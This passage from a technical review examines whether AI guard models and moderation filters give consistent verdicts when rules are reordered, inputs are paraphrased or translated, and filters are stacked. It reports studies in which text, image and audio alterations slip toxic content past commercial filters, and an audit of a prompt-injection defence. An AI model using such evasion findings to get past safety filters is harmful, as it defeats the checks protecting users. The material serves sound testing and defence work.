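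The shuffling test ran at temperature zero without a repeat-run baseline, so some of the changes may come from rerunning the model rather than from shuffling. The team also ran several models 15 times each on 100 of the GuardSet-X texts, at higher temperatures, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy was the same every time. If its answers had varied between runs, the changes would be unlikely to cancel out exactly each time, so most of its 20% inconsistency probably comes from the order. GuardReasoner-3B's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the cause of its inconsistency is less certain.

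*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) shows how much a baseline of repeated runs can matter. The study tested 18 general models that accept both text and images, presenting each question with its answer options, passages or images in six different orders. Even the most consistent model, Gemini Pro 3.1, gave more than one answer to 13.4% of the questions. On medical questions with retrieved passages, its answers varied for 20% of the questions across six orders, but also for 11% across six runs in the same order.

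### How a guard can score well without using the rules

A benchmark usually tests a guard model on each text once, with one list of rules in one order. The violating texts tend to look bad whatever the rules are, and the list contains the rule they break. A guard that has learned to recognise threats and insults can then score well without using the list, and nobody notices until a developer deletes a rule. Similarly, if the relevant rule tends to appear in the same part of the list, a guard can come to rely on its position, which causes no problems until someone reorders the rules.

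Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found that this shortcut is widely available. They trained simple word-count models without the rules. On DynaBench, a benchmark made for guards with custom policies, one such model separated violations from compliant texts with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They examined seven public benchmarks and judged four unusable for testing whether a detector reads its rules.

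They then tested LPG-4B, the guard that Li and colleagues built to avoid these failures. When they rewrote the violated rule so that the list allowed what it had forbidden, only 7.1% of the guard's verdicts changed. Yet LPG-4B correctly cited the position of the governing rule 91 to 95% of the time. It seems to find the rule on the right topic and then flag the text without checking whether the rule forbids it.

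To rule out shortcuts altogether, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases, in which neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the verdict. A set might look like this:

| | Company kept the data for 400 days | Company kept the data for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data within 90 days | violation | compliant |
| Keep data for at least 90 days | compliant | violation |

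A guard that ignores the rule gives both cells in a column the same verdict, so it can't get a whole set right. Random guessing gets all four cells right in 6.25% of sets, and LPG-4B did so in 1%. A general 8-billion-parameter model got no sets right when it had to answer in one token, and 74.4% when it could reason step by step. The reasoning test covered only 40 sets and one prompt, but its result agrees with the deletion test, where reasoning raised Qwen3-4B from 64% to 82%. Reasoning is slow, though. In tests by Li and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B took over eight seconds per text, compared with a quarter of a second for the plain version.

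### Tightening and rewording rules

There is less evidence on adding rules. Tightening a rule is a similar edit, because everything the old version forbade remains forbidden. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, tested such edits on a small guard with two outputs, one choosing between "compliant" and "violation" and the other between "safe" and "unsafe". They wrote 30 cases in which an edit changed the right answer and 30 in which it did not. The compliance output was right on all 30 cases where the answer stayed the same, but followed the edit in only 21 of the 30 where it changed. For example, when the limit for keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, it still labelled all six affected cases compliant. The safety output followed all 30 edits, but it also flagged six cases in which data was kept for 14 days, which was allowed. A product's behaviour would therefore depend on which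 output its developer used.

When the same guard sorted 24 actions into categories, reversing the list of categories reduced its correct answers from 23 to 18. These are small samples of constructed cases, so the exact rates mean little.

Rewording a rule can matter as much as moving it. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) studied a safety judge, a language model that decides whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, much as an output guard does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six chatbots' answers to 400 harmful requests under 12 prompts that all used the same definition of harm. Half the prompts told the judge to assess each claim separately and half to assess the answer as a whole. Within each half, some prompts described the judge as an expert and others didn't. Each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

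The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a difference of 24.2 points. Changing the wording while keeping the structure and expert description fixed moved the share by up to 20.1 points. One strict prompt called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while a more lenient one called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The prompts had other differences that few developers would expect to matter. Between the two wordings with the most different results, at least 20% of the verdicts on DeepSeek's answers must have changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the total.

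The effect varied widely by category. The rate changed by 39.6 points for copyright requests and by no more than 5.4 for any other category, and GPT-4.1's overall rate changed by only 2.1. Whether a close paraphrase of a song infringes copyright is debatable, so small differences in tone may change the verdict. The harassment rate didn't change, but only because the judge found no harmful answers in that category under any prompt. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate.

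### Fixes that reduce violations

The most common remedy is to train on varied lists of rules. To train LPG, Li and colleagues paired each of about 40,000 texts with a newly drawn and shuffled list, so the model almost never saw the same list twice. When they shuffled half the lists in DynaBench and deleted the violated rules for 30% of the violating texts, LPG-4B's accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%, while that of DynaGuard-4B, a smaller version of DynaGuard, fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. LPG also compresses its reasoning into ten internal steps, but a version without those steps still scored 68.1%. Most of LPG's lead therefore probably comes from its training data, though that data differs from DynaGuard's in more than the variety of its lists.

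The recipe may also explain why LPG so rarely changes its verdict when a rule becomes permissive. Every unsafe training text came with the rule it broke, so training included few texts that look harmful but break no rule on the list. *SingGuard* (2026) describes training that covers this case by giving the model full, partial and reworded rule lists, and sometimes a single irrelevant rule, and recomputing the correct label each time.

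*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combined reordered and renumbered lists of up to 100 rules with edits that change what a rule permits. Its 8-billion-parameter guard reached 89.5% accuracy on the paper's own test set, against 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaBench, DynaGuard-8B scored higher, at 80.1% against 76.8%. Each guard outperformed the other on the benchmark that came with its own training data. Feng and colleagues say controlled experiments are still needed to establish which training choices produced the gains.

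LPG and AdaGuard also have to name the rules a text violates. This requirement guarantees none of the three properties, since LPG has cited rules accurately while misapplying them, and no published result seems to isolate its effect. Naming the rules does make errors easier to find. If the forum's guard still flags the spoiler after a moderator deletes the spoiler rule, it has to name another rule, such as the one against selling weapons, and a person can see at once that the post doesn't break it.

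Voting means running the guard on several random orders of the rules and taking the majority verdict. Suppose 80% of all possible orders lead to a flag. Two single runs in random orders then disagree 32% of the time, while two five-run votes disagree 11% of the time. Exact order-independence would require a vote over every order, which for eight rules means 40,320 runs. Paruchuri and colleagues found that voting improved accuracy only slightly, from 62.9% with one order to 64.8% with three and 64.0% with six.

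They also asked Gemini models to restate the evidence in a standard form before answering. On one set of medical questions, this cut the share of changed answers from 30% to 18% for Gemini Pro but slightly increased it for the smaller Gemini Flash. It had no effect on visual mathematics problems. The same model writes the restatement, so the restatement can depend on the order too.

### Fixes that are exact

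A program can put the rules into a fixed order, such as alphabetical, before the guard reads them. Every arrangement of the same rules then produces the same prompt, so a deterministic guard gives the same verdict and a guard that samples its answer flags the content with the same probability. Sorting takes little computation, but it restores only order-independence, and only for rules that don't refer to each other by position. The guard may perform poorly with the chosen order, and adding a rule can still make it pass content it had flagged. Sorting also hides a guard's sensitivity to order from a test that shuffles the rules beforehand, so a team comparing guards should shuffle them after sorting.

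Changing the model's architecture can nearly eliminate the effect of rule order. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes a video guard that processes each rule separately and assigns all the rules the same position. The weight the model gave each rule stayed nearly constant wherever the rule stood, varying slightly because the markers between rules still carried some information about position. Accuracy was 72.6% with this design and 65.2% without it. When the rules were both shuffled and reworded, accuracy was 64.7%, probably mainly because of the rewording, since order has little influence in this design.

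The guard can also judge the text under one rule at a time, with a program flagging the text if any run flags it:

v(R, x) = flag if g(rᵢ, x) = flag for at least one rule rᵢ in R

With a deterministic guard, reordering the rules can't change this verdict, and adding a prohibition can't clear a flag. Engines that apply rules by program can offer the same two guarantees, as *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proves for one design. Deleting a rule remains an unsolved problem, because a guard that judges the text alone will also flag the spoiler under the weapons rule. A rule also has to stay with its exceptions.

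Judging each rule separately takes one run per rule and, as with splitting a text into segments, produces more false positives. If each rule independently has a 1% false positive rate, a guard that checks 100 rules flags 63% of harmless texts. Feng and colleagues tested a commercial model, Jev, that returns a probability for each rule, and counted a text as a violation if any probability reached 0.5. Their figures imply that Jev wrongly flagged about 23% of the compliant examples in their test set, compared with 3% for their own guard, which gives one verdict on the whole list. The two models differ in other ways, but a developer who judges rules separately will probably need a stricter threshold for each rule as the list grows.

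## Rewording the input without changing its meaning

A threat is still a threat if the sender misspells a word, uses a synonym or posts the text as an image. Invariance requires a filter to classify all these versions the same way. Metamorphic tests have examined this property more directly than any other on commercial filters. Three studies led by Wenxuan Wang covered 13 moderation services for text, images and audio, from companies including Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent.

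### Error finding rates

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, tested three text services. They first ran a pilot study of 2,000 real messages in English and Chinese, in which three annotators found 121 toxic messages that the senders had altered to get past moderation. The team grouped the alterations into 11 metamorphic relations. Under each relation, a toxic text must still be flagged after a certain kind of change to its characters, words or surroundings.

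Their measure is the error finding rate. They ran known toxic texts through a service, kept only those it flagged, altered them and counted how many now passed:

error finding rate = altered texts that pass ÷ all altered texts

The result can be far higher than the flip rate over all inputs. Suppose a forum's filter flags 2% of messages, all of them toxic. A change in spelling lets half of these through and triggers a flag on 1% of the other messages. The error finding rate is 50%, but the flip rate is only about 2%:

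0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02

The error finding rate also leaves out toxic texts that the service missed in their original form. Google's service flagged 1,306 of 1,633 abusive texts but only 168 of 537 pornographic ones, so the test excluded the other 369 pornographic texts. A service that flags only blatant texts may therefore do better on this measure than a more sensitive one, and a service that flags everything would get the best possible score, 0%.

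### Results for text, images and audio

The abstract gives error finding rates of up to 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu (though the detailed results include a rate of 52.2%) and 82.5% for Huawei. Each figure is the highest rate across the relations and kinds of toxic content, on inputs chosen to fail. The team copied alterations from people trying to evade moderation and applied most of them to the words most typical of toxic text. Other rates were much lower. For example, one word-level change to abusive text caused no errors at Baidu or Huawei, although its error finding rate at Google was 68.2%.

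Wang, Huang and colleagues did the same for pictures of text in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023). Their tool, OASIS, uses 21 relations derived from 240 deliberately altered images in a pilot study of 5,000. All five services they tested had an error finding rate of 100% for at least one relation. Every rate in the results is an even number, which suggests that each test used only 50 images.

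A service's highest miss rate is a poor guide to how it handles typical evasion. Google's service missed every abusive image with one alteration, but the annotators had found that alteration only once in the pilot study. The most common alteration appeared in 46.3% of the altered images in that study, and the service missed only 6% of abusive images altered this way. Its average miss rate for abusive images across all 21 relations was 56%, which falls to about 35% when each relation is weighted by how often it appeared in the pilot study. Even 35% may overstate how often real attempts succeed, because the pilot images came from sites whose own moderation had presumably removed many of the less successful attempts.

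*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, September 2025) extended the method to speech, testing five commercial services with 14 relations. The error finding rates were 38.6% for Gladia, 18.3% for AssemblyAI, 35.1% for Baidu, 16.7% for Nextdata and 51.1% for Tencent. These are "up to" figures in the abstract but averages in the results section. Averages must be closer to the truth, because the highest rate for a single relation was between 75.8% and 100% for every service. Comparing the 51.1% for audio with the 83.9% for text therefore doesn't show that audio services are more robust. Most of the audio services seem to transcribe the speech and then classify the transcript, so some of the errors probably come from the transcription.

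### Normalizing the text and retraining the filter

A service can rule out some of these errors by first converting the text to a standard form, for example by replacing unusual characters with ordinary letters, and giving the filter only that form. Sorting a guard model's rules similarly removes the effect of their order.

Wang and colleagues cite a Baidu patent for a step like this and suggest that such rules explain why the commercial services had lower error rates than research models. But the method can merge two messages that differ in meaning, and no program can reduce every paraphrase to one standard wording.

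Another remedy is to train on the failures. In the text study, the team took 300 altered texts that had fooled a research model and added them to its training data. The model's error finding rates fell from 12–81% to 0–6%, while its accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed (91.5% to 91.2%). For images, training on 1,000 failures reduced the rates from 44–100% to 4–36%. These gains apply to the kinds of change used in the training, so a new kind might still fool the model.

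The added examples in both 2023 studies were all toxic, so the models may have learned to treat the alteration itself as a sign of toxicity. If so, they would flag a user who misspells a harmless word. Neither study reports a test on altered harmless texts, but the audio study reports one on altered harmless clips. Retraining cut its research model's average error rate across 12 kinds of change from 50% to 7% for insults and from 63% to 7% for pornography. The rate for harmless clips rose from 1.4% to 3.3%, even though the training data included altered harmless clips. Most of these tests had only 20 clips of each type, so the rise could be due to chance.

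### Six guard models and ordinary paraphrases

A paraphrase is a milder test than a deliberate disguise. The November 2025 study *Guarding the Meaning*, by two researchers at Qualcomm, tested Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, each in two sizes. A small language model answered prompts from a hate-speech dataset, paraphrased its own answers, and discarded paraphrases that it classified as changing the meaning. Each guard model scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5.

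The researchers counted an answer as flipped if any of its paraphrases received a different verdict, so the flip rate depends on the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping, about 40% of answers with ten paraphrases would count as flipped. The rates of 83% and 50% for the larger Llama Guard 3 are therefore shares of answers with at least one flip, not shares of paraphrases that flipped.

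The study's overall flip rate is the unweighted average of three rates, one each for answers that the guard first scored as unsafe, uncertain and safe. The larger Llama Guard 3 averaged 44.5%, but only 0.25% of the answers it first scored as safe flipped. If 95% of answers were in that group and the rest were split evenly between the other two, 3.6% of all answers would flip.

The most convincing evidence comes from a set of refusals that people wrote and checked. A refusal should count as safe whatever the question. The larger Llama Guard 3 gave each of 19 alternative wordings an average score of at least 0.959. Yet for 12 of them, the score differed from the standard refusal's by more than 0.9 on at least one question. A guard can therefore judge a refusal correctly after almost every question and still badly misjudge it after a particular one.

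### Training a guard to agree with itself

The researchers then trained the guards to be more consistent, without using labels. For each set of n paraphrases with scores p₁, …, pₙ, they chose a common target p̂ and adjusted the guard to reduce the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Training guards to match the average score across rewordings sharply reduced flips between "safe" and "unsafe", but it also pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy on BeaverTails by about a percentage point. Some guards no longer gave any answer a confidently unsafe score. Training for consistency alone can therefore move a guard towards passing everything.

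Their preferred target depends on how the scores are spread. If most are low and a few are much higher, the target is the 25th percentile. If most are high and a few are much lower, it is the 75th, and if the spread is roughly even, it is the 40th. Here are two invented sets:

| Scores of five paraphrases | Average | Target | What the guard learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.15 | to flag the two versions it had passed |
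| 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.85 | to pass the two versions it had flagged |

In the second set, the guard learns to pass those two versions even if flagging them was right, because the method has no labels and can only follow the majority.

Results after training with this target were mostly better:

| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
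| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |

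The abstract reports a 58% reduction in variability, which is the average relative fall in the flip rate. The 2.5% gain in accuracy is also relative and amounts to about 1.6 percentage points. Consistency doesn't ensure accuracy, since the smaller ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate after training and was still wrong about half the time.

Calibration error measures the gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. A guard that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has a gap of 0.2. Training reduced the error for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma but increased it for both versions of Granite Guardian, which were the best calibrated before training. The largest reduction in the table is about 35%, less than the "up to 40%" in the abstract.

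The paper also argues that better calibration makes a guard more consistent, but its evidence for this is weak. The researchers used temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) / T

Scaling divides a score's log-odds by a positive number, which doesn't change their sign. No score therefore crosses the 0.5 threshold, and no verdict changes, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. ShieldGemma's flip rate for uncertain answers fell from 50% to 3% only because scaling moved other answers into the uncertain group.

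The researchers also tried four styles absent from the training data, including legal language and pirate talk. Of the 18 flip rates they measured, 14 fell and four rose. The larger Granite Guardian became slightly less consistent on these styles, and its average flip rate rose from 35.9% to 38.5%.

Newer guards may be less sensitive to paraphrase. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports tests of AI agent guards on English instructions reworded in six ways. Only one combination of guard and rewording reduced the share of harmful cases caught, by 1.3 percentage points. For most guards, heavy rewording caused no more flips than light rewording. The two exceptions were Gemma 4 26B, whose flip rate rose from 0.6% to 1.6%, and Qwen 3.5 4B, whose rate rose from 0.7% to 1.8%. Style affected false positives more. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered one guard's false positive rate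 by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0.

### Which rewordings keep the harm

A flipped verdict counts as an error only if the new version is as harmful as the old one. In the three moderation studies, annotators rated samples of the altered inputs from 1 to 5 on whether they were still toxic. The averages were 4.51 for text, 4.46 for images and 4.91 for audio. These averages are reassuring about the altered inputs as a whole, but the samples were not limited to the failures, where inputs that are no longer harmful tend to be more common.

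A change can also keep a message's meaning but make it harder to understand. Wang and colleagues note that after one of their image changes, people struggle to read the text and have to undo the change with editing software. An insult that few readers bother to decode probably does less harm, so a moderation team could reasonably treat it as less urgent.

Paraphrases can change a meaning without anyone noticing. One pair in *Guarding the Meaning* turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access". The paraphrase lets authorized people in, and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. A model screened the paraphrases, but in a benchmark test only 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. Its precision on real paraphrases was probably higher, since only about a quarter of the benchmark pairs were equivalent. A stricter setting raised precision on the benchmark to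 92% but found only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a more demanding automatic check. A second model estimates the probability that each version entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. The test accepts the pair only if the lower of the two probabilities exceeds a threshold τ:

min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)) > τ

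Checking entailment in both directions catches omissions. "He threatened the teacher with a knife" entails "He threatened the teacher", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first, so the check should reject the pair. The check suits statements better than requests, because a question such as "How do I pick a lock?" is neither true nor false.

Human readers can judge requests too. Moshood and colleagues, whose three readers confirmed 19 of 312 apparent failures by two chatbots, also break down the results by the last change made to each request:

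| Last change to the request | Apparent failures | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one social group with another | 100 | 3 |
| Paraphrasing the whole request | 95 | 8 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 50 | 4 |
| Deleting an adjective or adverb | 33 | 1 |
| Adding an adjective or adverb | 32 | 3 |
| Switching between first and third person | 2 | 0 |

Too few cases are confirmed to rank the changes, but some are obviously risky. Replacing "poor people" with "rich people" may turn a hateful joke into a mild one. Deleting "secretly" from "How do I secretly record my neighbour?" removes the reason for concern. Switching from "I want to hurt myself" to "he wants to hurt himself" changes who needs help, and a self-harm policy may well treat the two differently. A tester should therefore decide which changes are neutral under a particular policy before counting flips.

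### Tests taken from a developer's own claims

A tester can take the property from developers' published claims about how their systems behave. Moshood and colleagues took theirs from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe the models' safety. They identified 56 safety claims and judged that an outsider could test 29 of them by sending prompts. If a model refused a harmful request but answered a reworded version, that would be evidence against 11 of the 29. It would be consistent with another claim, that the models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts.

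The benchmark had suitable prompts for nine of the 11 claims. Both chatbots refused over 95% of the prompts in their original wording, but the confirmed failures contradicted six of those nine claims.

These tests covered whole chatbots, not separate filters. Six of the claims that outsiders couldn't test were about one part or configuration of a system in isolation, and the team's criteria give a guardrail as an example of such a part. A developer can send text straight to its own filter, so it could test a claim that the filter catches a certain kind of request on paraphrases before publishing the claim.

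### The same message in another language

Translation changes an input's words but can preserve its meaning. *MrGuard* (2025) defines a guard model's cross-lingual consistency as the share of translated pairs in which both versions receive the same label. The flip rate is one minus this share. Training the paper's guard made it more consistent between English and other languages, especially on unsafe prompts, although consistency was not a training goal.

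Results for chatbots depend heavily on how researchers count agreement. *IndicSafe* (2026) compares the safety of chatbots' answers to the same prompts in South Asian languages. It reports that safety judgements diverged about 90% of the time, but also that Grok 3 was 85% consistent across languages. The two figures probably use different definitions. One of the paper's measures counts a prompt as consistent only if every translation gets the same label, which becomes less likely with each added language. If ten translations each independently matched the English label 85% of the time, all ten would match for only about 20% of prompts. Comparing languages two at a time avoids this problem and shows developers which languages need work.

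Translations need the same human check as paraphrases. A mild insult can become a serious one when translated, and a translation program may soften a threat or miss a slang term. When a filter flags the English version of a message and passes the Hindi one, someone who reads both languages has to decide whether the filter or the translation is at fault.

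## When the order of filters changes the result

Most products run several filters on the same message, and the stack they form is a function with its own properties. Even if every filter passes its own tests, the stack's verdict can depend on how the developer arranged the filters. The verdict can also change from "flag" to "pass" when somebody adds a filter to make the product safer.

### Combining verdicts with a veto rule

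Write 1 for "flag" and 0 for "pass". If n classifiers read the same text x and one flag is enough to block it, the combined verdict is the largest of the individual ones:

V(x) = max(v₁(x), …, vₙ(x))

Rearranging a list of numbers or repeating an entry doesn't change its maximum, so reordering the classifiers or running one twice can't affect V. Adding a number can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a new classifier can block more texts but can't unblock any. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the same for gates, which are checks on whether an AI agent's proposed action may go ahead. Its proof allows any finite number of verdicts, provided they have a fixed ranking from most permissive to most restrictive.

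The argument assumes that every classifier reads the same text and that each verdict depends only on that text. Guard models that sample their verdicts need a small adjustment. If the guards flag a text independently with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the stack blocks it with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This doesn't depend on the order either, and adding a guard can't lower it. But running the same guard twice now makes a block more likely.

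Order can still affect the logs. Many developers save time by ending the checks at the first flag, so the log shows only the reason from the first filter to flag the message. Reordering the filters might reduce the number of blocks logged as "harassment" and increase the number logged as "threats", even though the stack blocks the same messages.

### Votes and averages

Suppose three classifiers, each with a threshold of 0.5, score a message 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The developer then adds two more, which score it 0.3 and 0.1:

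| Rule for blocking | Three classifiers | Five classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier flags | block | block |
| At least two flag | block | block |
| More than half flag | 2 of 3: block | 2 of 5: pass |
| Average score above 0.5 | 0.60: block | 0.44: pass |

None of these rules depends on the order of the classifiers, but a majority vote and an average aren't monotone. Both count a pass from a new classifier as evidence that the message is harmless, which is a poor assumption when the new classifier looks for a different kind of harm. A team that adds a spam detector and a malware detector to three threat classifiers gives two votes to filters that will pass almost every threat.

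Requiring a fixed number of flags avoids the problem, since extra passes don't count against a flag. But then a single classifier can no longer block anything by itself.

Weighted averages can also take away a classifier's power to block a text alone. Suppose the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1 and the stack blocks a text when Σ wᵢsᵢ(x) > τ. If classifier j scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is wⱼ, so classifier j can block a text alone only if wⱼ > τ. With a threshold of 0.5, at most one classifier can have that much weight. Five equally weighted classifiers can each block a text alone only if the threshold is below 0.2. *One Gate Is Not Enough* includes an extreme case in which one of three gates has all the weight, and its approval alone admits an action that another gate vetoed.

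Averaging is still useful for classifiers that measure the same thing, because it can cancel out some of their errors. A developer could average the scores of the three threat classifiers and then combine the result with the spam and malware detectors under a veto rule.

### A redactor before a threat classifier

Someone writes "I'm going to kill Dana tonight". A redactor that deletes names turns this into "I'm going to kill tonight", which a comedian might say before a show. If the threat classifier runs after the redactor, it may well pass the message. If the classifier runs first, it can detect that the sentence has a target.

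A placeholder keeps more of the meaning, because "I'm going to kill [PERSON] tonight" still has a target. But it can cause a false alarm. "I'm going to kill Bowser tonight" is about a video game villain, and after redaction it looks the same as the threat to Dana.

With the classifier first, the verdict is v(x). With the redactor f first, it is v(f(x)). The order makes no difference if, for every text,

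v(f(x)) = v(x)

A classifier is invariant under redaction if it gives a message the same label before and after redaction. A team can test this by running the classifier on both versions of stored messages and counting the labels that change. There seem to be no published figures for any deployed redactor and classifier.

Filtering toolkits make such combinations easy to build. *NeMo Guardrails* describes NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, in which an input filter may reject a message or alter it, for instance by masking sensitive data. The toolkit can also run filters in parallel. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that filters which change the input can then give wrong results, because the outcome depends on timing, and advises developers to run them in sequence. If they run in parallel, the same message could get different verdicts depending on whether the redactor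 finished before the classifier started. Running the filters in sequence makes the result repeatable, but the developer still has to choose the order.

Putting the classifier first is better for detecting threats, but the classifier then reads the personal data, which may be unacceptable if another company runs it. In that case the redactor could use more informative placeholders, such as [CHILD] or [PUBLIC_OFFICIAL]. If the classifier may see the original, the developer can run it on both versions and block the message if either is flagged. The order of the filters then no longer affects the result, but the false alarm about Bowser remains.

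A stack with two rewriters has the further problem that the rewriters may not commute, like the web encoders that Saxena and colleagues studied.

### Stages that clear earlier flags

Many cascades start with a cheap, broad filter and use a more careful one to correct its mistakes. A stage that can only add flags turns the current verdict v into max(v, a), where a is the stage's own verdict. A stage that can only clear flags turns it into min(v, c). Stages that add flags can run in any order among themselves, and so can stages that clear them. When a stack mixes the two kinds, the possible results are

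min(max(v, a), c) if the clearing stage runs last

max(min(v, c), a) if the adding stage runs last

The two orders give different results only when a = 1 and c = 0, meaning that one stage classifies the text as harmful and the other classifies it as harmless. The stage that runs last then determines the result.

Both kinds can occur inside a single guard model. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard that predicts several things about a text at once and combines the predictions with fixed rules. One rule changes "safe" to "unsafe" if the guard predicts any category of harm. Another changes "unsafe" to "safe" if it predicts that a chatbot's answer is a refusal. The paper calls these overrides monotonic, which is true of each one separately, but they work in opposite directions. The answer "I can't help with that, though most people start with fertiliser"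 could trigger both, and its verdict would then depend on which rule ran last.

### An audit of a layered defence

Letting later stages clear flags can improve accuracy, and an audit of CASCADE measured by how much. CASCADE looks for prompt injection, which is text planted to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. Its developers did the audit themselves and reported it in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026). They first published results in April 2026, but the figures below come from a later revision, which uses a run from 29 August and corrects several earlier claims.

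CASCADE's rule stage matches known patterns, and a second stage compares the text with 565 reference examples. A policy stage then combines their outputs and either allows the text, refers it to a person or blocks it. The table counts a referral or a block as a flag:

| | Malicious records (3,479) | Benign records (1,521) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the rule stage | 2,906 | 801 |
| Flags that later stages cleared | 77 | 750 |
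| Flags that later stages added | 468 | 127 |
| Flagged by the whole pipeline | 3,297 | 178 |

The rule stage flagged 3,707 of the 5,000 records, including 83.5% of the attacks and 52.7% of the benign records. The later stages raised the share of attacks detected to 94.8% and cut the false positive rate to 11.7%. If the rule stage's flags had been final, as under a veto rule, the pipeline would have detected 97.0% of the attacks but also flagged 61.0% of the benign records. Breaking monotonicity therefore meant 77 fewer detections and 750 fewer false alarms.

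Nearly all of that benefit comes from one peculiarity of the test data. The set includes 747 benign records in which an ordinary text follows the same few sentences about a tool call. The rule stage flagged every one of them and the whole pipeline flagged only 24, so these records account for 723 of the 750 cleared false alarms. On the 1,719 records without any such added sentences, the later stages cleared just 27 false alarms. The published counts imply that they also cleared 26 or 27 correct flags there, so on ordinary texts the trade was about even. A developer whose first stage has no comparable fault may gain little by letting later stages overrule it. (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tuned CASCADE on the records they tested it with, so all these rates are probably too favourable.)

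The pipeline also left most of its flags for a person to decide. It blocked only 51 records and referred 3,424, or 68.5% of all traffic, for human review. Few products could staff that many reviews.

The order of the requests mattered as well. The data happened to contain 1,120 groups of identical texts, and in 13 of them the pipeline treated copies of the same text differently. Each time, the copy with the different outcome was among the first 48 records of the run. For example, the pipeline blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but only referred them when they appeared again. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced this to a component that adjusts the thresholds and uses different ones during a warm-up period, by default the first 50 requests. No combining rule can make a stack order-independent if its filters change their behaviour as they run. Shuffling stored requests and rerunning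 them would reveal such a problem.

In another configuration, a local language model, Llama 3, reviewed 1,628 of the referred records. It could turn a referral into a block, but a condition in the policy stage prevented it from clearing any. It judged 90 records harmless and was right about 57. Clearing those 90 would have reduced the false positives from 178 to 121 but increased the missed attacks from 182 to 215. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Since the flagged records go to a person anyway, catching the 33 attacks seems the better choice here.

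Stages that can only add flags can also cause errors. CASCADE has a filter meant for tool responses, but in this test it ran on the first 100 characters of the input. It blocked 27 records that the other stages would have allowed, and 23 of them were benign, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. No later stage could correct these mistakes.

### Training defences that undo each other

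Developers also make AI systems safer by retraining the model itself. These methods change the model's weights and are not filters, but their order can matter for a similar reason. If D₁ and D₂ are two training methods and M₀ is the original model, the result is

M₂ = D₂(D₁(M₀))

The second method starts from the first one's output, just as a second rewriter does. The final result is not the maximum of the two methods' results, so the second method can undo the first one's gain.

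Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, tested 144 ordered combinations of six methods (two each for safety, privacy and fairness) on six language models. In 57 combinations, the later method reduced the risk it targeted but increased the risk that the earlier method had reduced. This happened in 30 of the 48 combinations that started with a fairness method, 18 of the 48 that started with a safety method and 9 of the 48 that started with a privacy method.

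Reversing the order of two methods could remove the conflict between them. On the smallest Llama model, a method for removing memorized information undid 31% of the gain from earlier safety training. When the safety training came second, it slightly improved the privacy result.

The team trained each combination only once, and the definition of a conflict includes very small losses. In 19 of the 57 conflicts, the later method undid less than 5% of the earlier gain, so another training run might well give a different result. CAT, a safety method that trains a model against disturbed inputs, shows the clearest pattern. It conflicted with a fairness method applied earlier in all 12 cases, undoing between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain.

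Meng and colleagues largely prevented the damage in six conflicts they selected. While training the model with the second method, they penalized it whenever its internal representations moved against the changes that supported the first method. The first method's protection then stayed the same or improved, and the second method kept at least about 97% of its gain.

### Letting the strictest verdict win

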